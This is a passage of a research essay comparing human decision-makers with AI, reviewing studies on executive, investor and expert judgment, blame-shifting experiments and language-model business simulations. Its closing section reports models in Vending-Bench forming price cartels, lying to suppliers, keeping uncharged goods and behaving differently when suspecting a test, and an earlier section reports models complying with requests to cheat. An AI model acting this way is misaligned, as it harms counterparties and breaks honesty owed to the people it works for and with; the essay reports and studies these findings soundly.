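The dispute remains open, though more of the later work favours a substantial effect. Keller and colleagues (2022) repeated an earlier study on a much larger sample and generally confirmed its high estimate, a result listed in FORRT's *Toward more accurate contextualization of the CEO effect on firm performance*. But a large effect would not show that chief executives are good, because the effect is defined as the variation in performance, "positive or negative", that they explain (Quigley et al., 2021). A larger effect increases both a company's gain from replacing a poor chief executive with a mediocre AI and its loss from replacing a good one.

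Unexpected absences are better evidence that individual chief executives matter, because they do not depend on how the company is doing. Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020) used Danish hospital records and found that profitability and investment suffered when a chief executive was in hospital, while the absence of other senior executives had no similar effect. Quigley, Crossland and Campbell (2017) examined 240 sudden deaths of chief executives in the United States between 1950 and 2009 and found that share price reactions, up or down, had grown markedly over the period. These reactions measure investors' beliefs, and chief executives might matter less than investors think. A hospital stay interrupts all of an executive's work, including calming lenders and settling quarrels, so its effect does not show how much judgment alone matters.

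*Does Management Matter?* (2013), by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, reports the best experiment on management, though little of what it tested was judgment. The researchers gave free consulting to randomly chosen plants of large Indian textile firms and compared them with plants that received only a brief diagnosis. The consultants introduced a standard list of practices, such as recording defects, maintaining machines on a schedule and tracking stock. Productivity rose by 17% in the first year, so management clearly matters. The owners had mostly not known about these practices or had not believed that they would be profitable. The trial is most relevant to the owner of a badly run firm, for whom competent, ordinary advice is already a large improvement.

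### Investors

Fund managers face a much stricter test than executives because market prices show the results of their decisions every day. Investors can also choose an index fund instead, which holds the shares in an index at very low cost and needs hardly any judgment.

Most active fund managers do worse than the market index. In the first half of 2026, 67% of actively managed American large-company funds trailed the S&P 500, compared with 79% in 2025, Ganti, Flaherty and Didio report in *SPIVA U.S. Mid-Year 2026*. Short periods can mislead, since a fund that holds less of the largest companies than the index does will trail whenever those companies lead the market. The results are worse over ten years. InvestmentNews' *Active funds gained ground in 2026* (2026) reports that 25.5% of active funds for large companies with cheap shares survived and beat their passive benchmark, as did 10.5%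 of those for a mixture of large companies and 5% of those for fast-growing ones. Of the funds for fast-growing companies that existed 20 years ago, 66% have closed and fewer than 1% beat their benchmark.

Active managers do better in some other markets. Ganti and colleagues found that only 38% of emerging-market funds and 35% of funds for small foreign companies underperformed in the first half of 2026. Fees explain only part of why active funds underperform. Morningstar's *Active fund manager success rates ticked up* (2026) reports that choosing from the cheapest fifth of active funds improved an investor's odds in 16 of 20 categories. But S&P Dow Jones Indices' *SPIVA Institutional Scorecard Year-End 2025* reports that 67% of institutional accounts in large American shares trailed the S&P 500 in 2025 even before fees.

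Success also rarely lasts. Advisor Perspectives' *S&P Persistence Scorecard Reveals Universal Struggles for Active Strategies* (2026) reports that no fund for medium-sized companies in the top quarter in 2021 stayed there for the full five years, and interprets such results as a sign of luck. But even a skilled manager would usually fail this test. A manager in the top quarter with a 50% chance of staying there each year would last four more years only one time in 16, compared with one in 256 by luck alone. With a modest number of funds, luck alone would probably leave none in the top quarter for all five years, but that result would not be very surprising even if a few managers had real skill.

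Barras, Scaillet and Wermers (2010) estimated how many managers of 2,076 American share funds were skilled between 1975 and 2006, after allowing for the good records that luck would produce. They estimated that by 2006 about 75% of funds earned just enough to cover their costs, 24% earned less, and 0.6% had skill that left investors better off. Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou (2019) objected that the method mistakes many good and bad funds for average ones, so the true share of skilled managers could be well above 0.6%.

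A manager can also be skilled without clients gaining anything. Investors send money to a fund that does well, and the fund grows until it runs out of underpriced shares to buy. Berk and van Binsbergen (2015) therefore measured the dollars a fund extracts from the market before fees. They found that the average fund gained about $3.2 million a year and that differences between managers lasted as long as ten years. On this evidence, fund managers are more skilled than their clients' returns suggest, but clients choosing between a human, an AI and an index fund care about their own returns. For large American shares, an AI that beat the typical manager could still be a worse choice than an index fund.

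### Officials and policy experts

The best-known study of policy judgment is *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), by the political scientist Philip Tetlock. Over about two decades, 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living gave some 80,000 probability estimates, for example on whether a government would fall or a country's growth would speed up. Events they called impossible happened about 15% of the time. Simple rules that extended recent trends were more accurate than the experts, and the experts were no more accurate in their own specialities than well-informed outsiders. Experts who drew on many ideas and doubted themselves did better than those who explained everything with one big theory.

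Many of Tetlock's questions were about events years away, and few of the experts had to act on their answers. His later forecasting tournaments mostly covered the coming months, and some people proved reliably good at forecasting them. *Noise*, a review in the Los Angeles Review of Books, notes that these people tended to be open to self-criticism and opposing views. Averaging their forecasts improved accuracy further. Few governments rely on such a group, but AI would have to perform much better to match one that did than to match one that relied on its usual advisers.

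Forecasting a programme's effects is closer to an official's work. Hirshleifer, McKenzie and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned places in Turkey's vocational training for unemployed people among applicants. The effect on employment was close to zero, much smaller than the officials running the training had expected. Officials may also be slow to learn from disappointing results. In experiments by Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville, policymakers and aid practitioners changed their minds more after good news about a programme than after bad news. These are only a few studies, and officials who run a programme have reasons to be hopeful about it. A finance ministry deciding whether to pay for the training might have been more sceptical.

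Officials are also inconsistent. The US agency that enforces safety rules for trucking companies found that identical violations could lead to different fines depending on the region and the investigator, according to Doherty and colleagues. Rules can reduce this inconsistency. According to strategy+business, sentences varied much less after Congress imposed sentencing ranges on federal judges in 1984, and the disparity doubled after the Supreme Court made the ranges advisory in 2005. Kahneman told Frueh that judges do not want to be made uniform, because many people think of justice as whatever an experienced and ethical person decides with full knowledge of the case.

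### Formula against expert

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinicians' predictions about patients with those of formulas that combined the same information using fixed weights. The formulas usually did at least as well, which led to decades of further tests. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) drew on 136 comparisons and found the formula "almost invariably equal to or superior to" the expert. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) put the formula's average advantage at only about 10% and found it substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies. Conversable Economist's *The Benefits and Dangers of Decision Making by Algorithm* (2025) reports that in the median study formulas were right 73% of the time and clinicians 68%.

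Consistency accounts for much of the gap. Doherty and colleagues explain this with an equation from research on judgment:

accuracy ≈ G × Re × Rs

Accuracy here is the correlation between a person's judgments and the outcomes. Re is how well the available facts predict the outcome, Rs is how consistently the person uses those facts, and G is how closely the person's weights match the best ones. If a manager weighs the facts perfectly (G = 1), the facts predict success with a correlation of 0.7 (Re = 0.7), and the manager's consistency is 0.6 (Rs = 0.6), the manager's accuracy is 1 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. A formula that applied the manager's own weights with perfect consistency would reach 0.7.

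A consistency of 0.6 is realistic. In a study by Roose and Doherty, 16 insurance agency managers judged 200 job applicants from written profiles, and their consistency ranged from 0.45 to 0.70. The average of all 16 managers' judgments had a consistency of 0.74, higher than any one manager's. By the same arithmetic, the least and most consistent managers would agree at only about 0.32 even if they had identical views on what makes a good recruit.

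Defenders of experts reply that the studies chose tasks on which intuition was bound to fail. Gary Klein, who studied firefighters and intensive-care staff, found professionals who made good decisions fast and could not always explain how. In *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein tried to settle their disagreement and concluded that intuition deserves trust when the environment is predictable enough and the person has had a chance to learn its patterns. Firefighters can learn them because they see within minutes whether they were right. Kahneman told Frueh that underwriters never find out whether they set the right premium, yet grow more confident with experience because they start to agree with their own earlier decisions.

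Financial analysts lose their advantage over statistical forecasts as feedback and predictability weaken. In *Noise in Expectations*, De Silva and Thesmar (2021) found that analysts predict company earnings better than statistical forecasts at short horizons but worse at longer ones. Analysts have information that the statistical forecasts leave out, and it helps them equally at every horizon. But their noise and bias grow steadily with the horizon and eventually outweigh that advantage.

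Acquisitions and national strategies meet neither of Kahneman and Klein's conditions, which is a reason to distrust executives' intuition about them, but less clearly a reason to trust a machine. Meehl's formulas needed many past cases with known outcomes, and the shortage of such cases also prevents executives from learning. A language model is trained on material about far more acquisitions than any executive has made, but most of it is what people wrote about the deals, including their excuses. Experts may also know an unusual fact that no formula includes. Kahneman accepted that people should be able to overrule a formula for a real deal-breaker, but thought they make mistakes when they adjust its answer for details that only feel important.

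### How high the human bar stands

On the skills that researchers have measured, human performance is easy to beat. A table of past returns gives better ranges for future returns than CFOs do, an index fund outperforms most managers of large-company funds, and trend lines forecast better than political experts. An AI system could probably meet the better-than-human requirement for consistency and calibration without being especially clever. People are considerably harder to beat where they get quick feedback or have inside information, and where an organisation averages independent opinions. Comparing an AI with one executive's unaided judgment sets a low standard, though that judgment may well be what the AI would replace.

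An acquisition requires abilities besides forecasting, and hardly any of the studies measure them. Someone could forecast the target's sales perfectly and still buy a company that the shareholders didn't need.

Choosing among values may be the hardest part to hand over, because people describe their own priorities badly. Doherty and colleagues recount an experiment in which negotiators from both sides re-enacted their talks after a bitter three-month strike at the Dow Chemical Company in 1971. Each negotiator rated 25 possible contracts that differed in pay, length, the use of operators and the number of strikers to be rehired, and also stated how much each issue mattered. The stated weights did not match the ratings very closely. The negotiators were also confident, wrongly, that they understood their counterparts, whom they had known for years. Directors who write down their priorities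 for an AI could misdescribe them too, and a system that followed the instructions exactly would then make decisions the directors did not want. Asking directors to recognise their priorities rather than describe them may work better. When 11 accounting students looked through statistical summaries of how 40 students had weighed job offers, seven picked out their own.

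## Experiments on blame and on defending decisions to superiors

In the earlier worked example, a manager handed a $100 million decision to a slightly worse AI because the board would halve the penalty for failure if the AI had made the decision. Managers will behave like this only if fear of blame influences their important decisions and the people who judge them are more lenient when they followed an AI. There is good evidence that fear of blame matters, but it is less clear whether following an AI reduces the blame. That seems to depend on who is judging and on what the manager did with the AI's advice.

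### How often managers protect themselves

People make a defensive decision when they choose an option to protect themselves from blame, even though they think another is best for the organisation. Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018), in *C. Y. A.*, asked 950 managers in a large German public administration how many of their ten most important decisions in the past year had a defensive component. The average was 2.5; four in five managers admitted to at least one, and 17% to five or more. One manager, under pressure from above, had given a job to an internal applicant over a better-qualified outside candidate. Another had kept a senior colleague who was damaging the team, to avoid a confrontation.

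People tend to under-report such behaviour, so the true rate could be higher. But the question opened with a statement that such decisions are frequent in organisations, which may have encouraged some managers to find examples.

One common way for managers to protect themselves is to hire a consulting firm after they have made a decision, so that they can blame the firm if it fails. An AI could provide similar cover for far less money, provided that superiors accept it as an excuse. It would help less with avoiding conflict with colleagues or subordinates, which was the most common kind of example in the survey, at 35% of those managers described.

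In *Coping with uncertainty*, Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues (2025) estimated that defensive decisions cost one organisation opportunities worth 10.8% of its annual revenue, though they call this a first estimate. In their experiment with 315 managers, defensive choices increased when staff felt unsafe taking risks and their leader also seemed inauthentic. An organisation that does not look for someone to blame therefore gives its managers less reason to use an AI as protection from blame.

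### Delegating an unfair choice

The standard experiment on shifting blame involves only people. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) put students in Zurich into groups of four to divide 20 points, each worth about $2.40. Player A could give everyone 5 points, or give 9 each to A and B and 1 each to the other two. A could also let B choose, and B gained just as much as A from the unfair split. Afterwards, one of the other two players could spend a point to take up to 7 points away from the rest of the group.

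Players who chose the unfair split themselves lost an average of 4.27 points to punishment. If A delegated and B chose the unfair split, A lost 1.31 points and B lost 3.96. Delegating removed more than two-thirds of A's punishment, even though A could have guaranteed a fair result and profited from the unfair one. Players anticipated this, and 56% delegated when somebody could punish them, compared with 17% when nobody could. In a ten-round version, punishers did not become harder on delegators, and the share of players who delegated rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five.

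In another version, A could delegate to a die that chose the unfair split 40% of the time. When the die chose the unfair split, A lost 2.98 points to punishment, about a third less than the 4.64 points A lost for choosing it personally. Bartling and Fischbacher suggest that people assign responsibility according to how much each player's action raised the probability of a bad outcome, and do not hold chance responsible.

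An AI could protect a manager from blame about as well as player B or only about as well as the die, depending on whether people think it makes choices. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) found that people blamed both autonomous machines and humans for breaking norms, and that blaming one reduced the blame they put on the other. This suggests that an AI that seems to decide for itself would be more like player B.

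### Handing the choice to a machine

Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, ran an experiment with 149 participants at a German university. Each participant solved logic puzzles, then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another person's bonus. Some could delegate to another participant, others to an algorithm set to make as many mistakes as the participants did. The person whose bonus was at stake could raise or lower the decider's pay by up to €4.

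Even after a failure, the average adjustment was usually a small reward. When the available delegate was an algorithm, participants who failed with their own answers received €0.85 on average, and those who failed by delegating received €1.30. When the delegate was a person, the averages were €0.73 and €0.83. Feier and colleagues conclude that people can shift blame to machines more easily than to other people, but the evidence is thin. Delegators received €0.45 more than non-delegators with the algorithm and €0.10 more with the human, a difference of about €0.35. Judging from the reported averages and p-values, chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

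Participants did not clearly take advantage of the leniency either. The share who delegated was 56% for the algorithm and 46% for a human, a difference that could again be due to chance. People mostly delegated when they thought they had done badly on the puzzles.

Managers may also delegate to avoid feeling dishonest, even if nobody could punish them. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), people watched a series of die rolls and were paid one cent per point reported. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others instructed a simple program to do it.

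| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
| --- | --- |
| Reporting in person | about 95% |
| Writing a rule for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Choosing example data to train the program | about 50% |
| Setting a dial between accuracy and profit | about 15% |

Someone who turns the dial towards profit can leave the details to the program, whereas someone who writes rules has to spell out the lie, for example by telling the program to report a six whenever the die shows a two. The 15% probably exaggerates the difference, because any setting short of full accuracy counted as cheating, but the overall pattern also held when the researchers compared the amounts reported. Managers usually give AI agents goals rather than rules, so the dial is closer to how they delegate.

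When participants wrote their instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and they asked language models no more often than they asked people. Across this task and a similar one about tax, human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of requests for full cheating, although refusing cost them money, while language models carried out roughly 60% to 95%. The models were GPT-4 and others of its generation, and they complied much less when the user's instructions included an explicit prohibition, so current models may behave differently. If current models do comply, a company that replaces subordinates with AI loses people who might have refused.

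About half of the participants who had the option delegated to the program, regardless of how they had to instruct it. Neither experiment therefore shows people delegating to machines to avoid blame the way Bartling and Fischbacher's players delegated to each other. The participants may not have realised that delegating could shield them from blame, and managers who use AI every day could learn this. Delegation also does not always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) found more cooperation when people let artificial agents play for them in a game about avoiding a shared loss.

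### Doctors before a mock jury

Much of the evidence on how people judge someone who used an AI comes from medicine. American juries consist of ordinary citizens, so researchers can recruit fairly realistic stand-ins for jurors through online surveys. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) gave 2,000 American adults a story about a doctor choosing the dose of a cancer drug. An AI recommends either the standard dose or one five times as large, the doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and the patient is harmed. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the study with new American participants, German adults and German doctors, whose views matter because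 German courts rely heavily on medical experts.

| Who judged | Accepted standard dose | Rejected standard dose | Accepted unusual dose | Rejected unusual dose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 3.87 | 5.09 | 4.55 |
| American adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 |
| German doctors, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.31 | 6.07 | 5.79 |

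A doctor who rejects an AI's advice to give the standard dose goes against both the AI and normal practice. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose separates the two effects. In 2020, agreeing with the AI protected American doctors more than following normal practice did. Agreement raised a doctor's rating by about 1.2 points, whether the dose was standard or unusual, while giving the standard dose raised it by about 0.7 points.

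By 2023, the AI's agreement added only about 0.4 points. Tobia and colleagues had predicted that the incentive to accept AI advice would grow as AI became more common, because people tend to consider common practices reasonable. The effect was instead smaller in the later survey, though two surveys cannot establish a trend.

People who override an AI risk the most blame when the AI turns out to have been right. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people judged radiologists who had missed something on a scan. In a case about bleeding in the brain, 56% sided with the patient when the story did not mention AI, 50% when an AI had also missed the bleeding, and nearly 75% when the AI had found it. With about 260 people per version, the six-point drop when the AI also missed the bleeding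 could be chance, but the increase when the AI found it is much too large to be.

These figures suggest that following an AI reduces the penalty by less than the half assumed in the worked example. If the penalty falls only in proportion to the mock jurors' verdicts, from 56 to 50, the manager delegates at stakes up to about $24 million instead of $136.5 million. The owner's limit is about $13.2 million, so the manager still delegates too much. But once an AI has given its advice, the manager also risks much heavier blame for rejecting it and being wrong.

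When the mock jurors learned how often the AI wrongly cleared a scan, the share who sided against a radiologist who had agreed with it fell from half to a third. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) reports a later experiment with 282 people. Nearly 75% found fault with a radiologist who read the scan only after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. Directors who write down their opinions before reading an AI's might gain similar protection if they override it.

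Doctors have mixed feelings about overriding AI. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (2026), 21 of 65 radiologists worried about their legal position when they did so. The British radiologists in *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software* (2026) were slightly wary at first but soon became comfortable with it.

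Doctors could also face blame for not consulting an AI. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* (2026) describes an emerging argument that ignoring a highly accurate tool could be negligent. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) argues that it is not negligent yet, because using AI is not yet customary. The mock-jury experiments do not settle this, because the doctors in Tobia and colleagues' scenarios had always consulted the AI, and the version of the brain case without AI never suggested that one was available. Similarly, until most companies consult an AI before an acquisition, a board probably has little reason to ask why its chief executive did not.

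### Judges and public bodies

Officials seem to get less protection from blame than doctors do. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, told Americans about a judge who gives probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then kills a pedestrian. On a 100-point scale, participants blamed a judge who had followed an algorithm's recommendation about 9 points more than one who had decided alone, and a judge who had overridden its advice to imprison the driver about 6 points more. A later survey found no clear difference between the three judges. Participants who read that the algorithm had recommended probation blamed it too, but they didn't blame the judge any less, contrary to what Meier and colleagues found. Some thought that a judge who agreed with the algorithm had failed to use the judgment their office requires.

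Judges may nevertheless expect algorithms to protect them from blame. Ozer and colleagues cite research by Albright on bail hearings in Kentucky, where a lenient recommendation from an algorithm made a lenient decision about 50% more likely in borderline cases. Albright thinks judges believed they would bear less of the blame for a mistake if the algorithm had recommended the decision. If so, officials may defer to AI because they expect to be blamed less, even though the public will not blame them less.

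Studies conflict on whether people blame an organisation less for an error when AI was involved. *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims' deservingness information* (Tao, Wan and Wen, 2025) found that 1,098 Chinese citizens blamed the government less for administrative errors if an AI had made them or helped to make them. *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* (Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues, 2025) found that 2,483 people in the Netherlands held public bodies just as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as for discrimination by staff. The difference in country or in type of error could explain the disagreement. The Dutch participants held a public body more responsible if it had built the algorithm itself, which gives an agency that fears blame a reason to buy one from a vendor.

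### Trust before and after a mistake

Whether a manager can defend a decision by pointing to an AI also depends on how much superiors trust the AI. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) let people bet on forecasts from either a human or a statistical model. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, including some wrong ones, were less likely to choose it, even when it had done better than the human. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people who had not seen any results gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

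These findings are compatible if people start out trusting algorithms and lose that trust when they see mistakes. A manager could then find it easy to get approval for an AI's plan, but hard to use the AI as an excuse after the plan fails.

The newer medical results are less discouraging for the manager. In Tobia and colleagues' study, the doctors who had accepted the AI's advice received the highest ratings, even though the advice had harmed the patient. When Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the study, accepting advice to give the standard dose still earned doctors in all three groups a higher rating than rejecting it. One mistake does not seem to make an AI's advice useless as an excuse, though a board that had seen the AI fail several times might be less forgiving. People may also be more reluctant to accept AI in moral decisions. Feier and colleagues cite Niszczota and Kaszás (2020),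 who found that people's preference for humans to make investment decisions is especially strong when the decisions have a moral side.

### When the nearest human takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how automation can expose its users to blame instead of protecting them from it. She uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure. This protects the system and its makers, as a car's crumple zone protects the passengers by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots reacted wrongly. Much of the blame fell on the pilots, although years of automation had left them little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

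A psychiatrist interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* (2025) thought that if a psychiatrist trusted a machine's assessment and the patient died by suicide, it would still be the psychiatrist's fault. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the body handling negligence claims against England's health service has received its first claims naming the use of AI as a possible factor.

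Using an AI to make decisions could protect one person in a company from blame while exposing another to it. Suppose a chief executive lets an AI set prices and appoints a junior manager to approve them. If the prices cause a scandal, the junior manager could be blamed for approving them. In Bartling and Fischbacher's game, the player who delegated escaped most of the punishment because someone else had made the final choice. The chief executive may therefore be protected more by the junior manager's approval than by the use of an AI.

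### From mock juries to boards and ministries

An AI's advice most helps a manager defend a decision when it matches what most people in the field would do and the manager agrees with it. It can also help defend an unusual choice, though less reliably. The decision becomes harder to defend if the manager rejected the AI's advice and the AI turned out to be right, or if the people judging the decision think it was the manager's job to decide personally.

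Companies usually learn how the acquisitions they made turned out, but not how the ones they rejected would have. A chief executive who buys a company against an AI's advice and loses money will look reckless, but one who rejects a deal the AI recommended will rarely face evidence of a mistake. Fear of blame should therefore make executives more willing to follow an AI when it advises against acting than when it advises a bold move. Officials already tend to avoid acting for fear of blame, even without AI. Battini and Decarolis, in *Defensive Administration*, describe officials who do nothing, or choose something less useful, for fear of personal losses.

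The experiments leave out much of what happens between managers and their superiors. The players in Zurich risked a few dollars among strangers, whereas a board works with its chief executive for years and can ask for the reasons behind a decision. The board may also have approved the AI, which would make it awkward to call the executive reckless for relying on it. A minister may face opponents who benefit from finding someone to blame, or a public inquiry like the one into Robodebt, an Australian scheme that used automated calculations to claim debts from welfare recipients. These pressures could make an AI more or less effective as an excuse.

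The mock jurors and survey participants also knew from the start that something had gone wrong. Strategic decisions often go years without a clear result, and in the meantime superiors can only judge whether the manager seems to have decided carefully. An AI can produce a long, well-argued report in minutes, so it may be most useful as a defence during those years.

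## Language models in charge of simulated companies and boards

In a simulation, researchers can learn within hours whether an AI system's advice was good or merely persuasive, which often takes years in a real organization. They can also give the system full authority over a company, let it go bankrupt and start again, which no real board would allow. But the designers decide how customers, rivals and suppliers behave, so a high score shows only that a model can run that simulated company.

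### A car company in 2024

From February to July 2024, 344 people ran a simulated American car company in a game described in Cambridge Judge Business School's *New research* (2024). In each round, which represented a year, players set prices, designs and strategy, trying to raise the company's market value without being dismissed by a virtual board. The players were students at Central and South Asian universities and senior executives at a South Asian bank, according to The Lowdown Blog's *Can Gen AI Really Outperform Human CEOs* (2024), which reprints the researchers' article. The researchers then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, play the same game and compared it with the two best students and two executives.

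GPT-4o did better than these four people on nearly every measure, including market share and profitability. But the virtual board fired GPT-4o sooner than it fired the students. GPT-4o kept pushing for growth until a market shock, such as the game's version of the Covid-19 pandemic, cut demand and prices. The students avoided rigid contracts, held little stock and expanded cautiously. The executives made the same mistake as GPT-4o, and the board also fired them sooner than it fired the students.

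Four people are too few for a general comparison between AI and humans. The researchers also picked the two students because they had done best, which in a game about surviving depends partly on luck with the shocks. An average student might have lasted no longer than GPT-4o. The bank's executives are more like the people an AI would replace, and GPT-4o earned more than they did but had the same weakness. One of the researchers founded the company that designed the game, and the company was also developing simulations to sell to corporations and governments.

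### A board made of chatbots

Stern (2026) reports in *Aye, robot* that researchers at the business schools INSEAD and Wharton gave the same agenda to six boards of human executives and one board of AI chatbots. According to *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?*, INSEAD's summary of the experiment, the AI board was made up of several agents that followed standard board procedure and kept track of the discussion in a shared, structured memory.

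Independent experts and AI assessors rated the boards on eight criteria: decision quality, how easily the company could implement the decision, collective learning, participation by directors, use of facts, fairness of the process, depth of exploration and the chair's performance. The AI board did better on almost all. Assessors said the human boards repeatedly discussed the options without settling on a strategy and made little use of the papers they had received. The AI directors quoted figures from those papers, resolved discrepancies between them and agreed on next steps. They were weaker at the informal parts of board work, such as building trust.

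These ratings measure how well a board deliberates, and nobody carried out the decisions to see whether they worked. A board can cite every figure, give everyone a turn and agree on a detailed plan for an acquisition that ruins the company. Chatbots produce complete sentences, while people interrupt one another and leave things unsaid, so a transcript probably makes a human discussion look worse than it was. AI assessors might favour arguments written in their own style, although the human experts reached similar conclusions. The experiment used only one AI board and one business case, so it cannot show how much an AI board's performance varies.

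The result still matters for delegation because the eight criteria resemble what shareholders can check long before they know whether a decision was right. So an AI board could become easier to defend than a human one without making better decisions.

### Four advisers who disagree

*Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduces CEO-Bench, which tests how language models handle the conflicting advice that chief executives often receive. The model has to move money between the divisions of an invented company. The heads of finance, technology, operations and marketing each know something the others do not, and each recommends a different plan. The test has 13 scenarios, some of which follow the same company over several rounds. A fixed set of rules scores the model's plan from 0 to 100, and many scenarios have more than one acceptable answer.

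The models had little trouble producing valid plans, in which the sums add up and no division gets more than its limit, and their average validity scores ranged from 79 to 93. They did worst at matching how bold a plan was to the company's circumstances, with scores from 58 to 70. The most common fault was excessive caution, which 21 of the 65 plans showed under the scoring rules.

Two of the companies show the difficulty. The first has a fast-growing division, but only about eight months of cash and a lot of debt. The second has invested heavily in a favoured division whose market has just shrunk by 35%.

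| Model | Money moved, first company | Score | Money moved, second company | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12% | 85 | 15% | 79 |
| Gemma-4-27B | 14% | 82 | 11% | 71 |
| Qwen-Plus | 7% | 68 | 22% | 88 |
| Nemotron-9B | 6% | 61 | 19% | 82 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21% | 54 | 3% | 35 |

Claude 3.5 Haiku followed the marketing chief's advice at the first company and took a large risk with scarce cash. At the second, it did not abandon a division that previous rounds had favoured. Qwen-Plus and Nemotron were too cautious at the first company but reversed course decisively at the second, where the evidence was clearer. Dai and colleagues conclude that models which engage more with conflicting advice tend to act less decisively.

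The reliability of these scores depends on the scoring rules. The first company's technology chief warned that the growing division could absorb only six percentage points of extra money until it had better infrastructure. Gemma moved 14% to that division and scored 82, while Nemotron stayed within the limit and scored 61. A cautious director could reasonably have scored Nemotron higher. Dai and colleagues tested five models, most of them small or older, ran each scenario once per model and had no human players. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the strongest current systems would perform, and they can't show whether executives would have chosen better.

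Other research also finds that models adjust poorly to risk. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with 360 people on three psychological tests. In one test, players saw ten red and blue boxes, guessed which colour hid a coin and bet on the guess. People bet little when the colours were split six to four and much more when they were split nine to one. OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet about 90% every time and earned the highest scores. Betting heavily whenever the odds are better than even maximises the average score in such a game, but it would be dangerous for a company that can go bankrupt.

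Dai and colleagues summarise two further 2026 studies, strategy simulations by Allen and McDonald and a study of conformity by Stoeber and colleagues. They report that models write coherent strategies but struggle to respond to rivals or to set a company apart from them. A preference for conventional strategies could even appeal to managers who, if they fail, would rather fail with a conventional strategy.

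Models may be more useful for judging plans than for making them. Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024) found that language models evaluated start-ups' strategies about as well as investors did. Doshi and colleagues (2025) found that a single model's ratings of business plans were often inconsistent and biased, but that averaging ratings across several models and prompts produced rankings similar to those of human experts. Agreement with experts is less impressive, though, if the experts are poor at predicting which businesses will succeed.

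### A vending machine for a year

In longer simulations, a model's early decisions can help or hurt it later. Andon Labs, a company that studies how AI agents run businesses, created one such test called *Vending-Bench 2*. An AI agent starts with $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco, and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and restocks the machine. Some suppliers overcharge or change the terms after agreeing to a deal, deliveries arrive late, and customers demand refunds. The test ends early if the agent fails to pay the machine's $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row.

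The leaderboard and Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) give these averages for late September 2026:

| Model | Balance after one year |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 |

All of them made the owner a good profit, but the designers estimate that a good strategy could earn about $63,000. Newer models do not always do better. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th in November, after placing small orders and bargaining weakly while suspecting that it was being tested.

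Model fees matter even in a business this small. A simulated year costs $810 in fees with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. On average, Astra ends the year with $1,087 more in the bank, which covers its extra $706 in fees and leaves the owner $381 better off. If the machine had half as many customers, Astra's lead would shrink to about $540, less than its extra fees, and Sol would be the better choice. The two average balances are also close enough that the difference could be due to chance.

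In another version of the test, several agents run machines at the same location and can email one another, and some of them fix prices. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. In a later game that Reece (2026) describes, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell a drink for less than $2.15, when each bottle cost them $1.50. Its competitors, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, agreed, and GPT-5.6 Sol immediately cut its price to $2.14.

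According to Andon Labs, Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, but it still lied to suppliers. In one case, it told a new supplier that its old supplier's prices were each about 21% lower than they really were. GPT-6 Sol also lied to suppliers, and it kept goods it hadn't been charged for.

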